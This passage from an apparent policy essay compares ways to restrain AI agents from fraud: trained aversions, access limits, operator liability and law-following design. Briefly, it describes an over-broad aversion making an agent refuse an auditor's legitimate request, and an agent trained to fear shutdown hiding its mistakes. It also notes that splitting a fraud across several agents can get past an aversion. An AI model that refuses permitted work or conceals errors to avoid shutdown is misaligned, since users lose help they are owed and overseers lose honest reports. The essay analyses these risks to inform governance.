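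An aversion might cover cases that no list of prohibitions includes. If training leads an agent to avoid deception, it may refuse to write a false expense claim, a forged receipt or a misleading email without a rule for each. This assumes that the agent learns the right category from its training examples and recognises new instances of it. The aversion may fail when the act looks unfamiliar, just as someone who couldn't bear to strike a victim may be undisturbed by signing an order to harm them. It may also fail when a user divides a fraud among several agents and gives each a harmless-looking part. An aversion can also be too broad. For example, an agent trained to avoid fraud might refuse to help an auditor describe a fraud.

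Further training can weaken a trained aversion to an act, but an agent without access to the payment system can't pay a false claim whatever it has learned. Access limits therefore suit acts that are easy to define and rarely necessary, such as transferring money without approval. An aversion is more useful against forms of deception that nobody has thought to list, though it isn't necessarily a moral inhibition. Penalties for effort are best used only to reduce waste, with separate checks for shortcuts.

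### Who bears the punishment

Legal sanctions deter people who have something to lose. An AI agent owns no money and wouldn't lose years of its life in prison. A court could order a company to switch it off or retrain it, but this would deter the agent only if it anticipated the order and acted to avoid it. Training an agent to fear shutdown could also give it a reason to hide its mistakes.

Becker's model applies more naturally to the operator, the person or company that runs the agent. An operator who expects to pay for the agent's offences has a reason to restrain it. The strength of that reason depends on how the law treats large numbers of acts. Suppose each false claim brings in $60 and has a 5% chance of being detected and fined $400. An operator who is fined only for the claims that investigators catch individually expects to lose $20 on each and keep $40, so filing 100 claims is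 worth $4,000. But the chance that investigators catch at least one of the 100 is over 99%. If that discovery leads them to the rest, the fines come to $40,000 against gains of $6,000. Repeating an offence many times can therefore make it riskier, provided that investigators can link the acts to one another and to the operator.

Operator liability fails in several situations. A small company may be unable to pay for the harm its agent does, and an anonymous operator may never face a claim. If a careful operator cannot foresee what the agent will do, a heavy sanction could deter useful work without preventing much harm. When the operator is a government, the people who would have to bring the case may answer to those who gave the order.

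*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes building agents to obey the law. In high-stakes settings, especially government, agents should serve their users only within the law and refuse orders to break its central requirements, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The law would impose duties directly on the agents. A human subordinate may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but an agent built only to obey its user would have neither motive. The proposal would design agents to refuse such orders without relying on fear of punishment.

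Critics can object that laws are often vague, conflict across borders, or depend on what a person intended. O'Keefe and colleagues answer this in part by pointing out that language models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so designers don't have to translate each statute into code. But reading a law correctly doesn't settle what an agent should do when courts disagree. People also tolerate minor breaches of many laws, and an agent that refused to commit any could be useless or oppressive. Limiting the duty to obey to serious offences reduces this problem but leaves others, including what an agent should do when a law against a serious offence is unjust.

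Customers may also prefer agents without such scruples. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent when it was a machine than when it was a person. If operators can choose whether their agents obey the law, those with the most to gain from breaking it are the least likely to choose obedient agents.

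A law-following agent would refuse only what the law already forbids, and there may be no law against an act that expense alone has prevented. Legislators had little reason, for example, to prohibit month-long tracking of ordinary people while it cost $184,800 per person.
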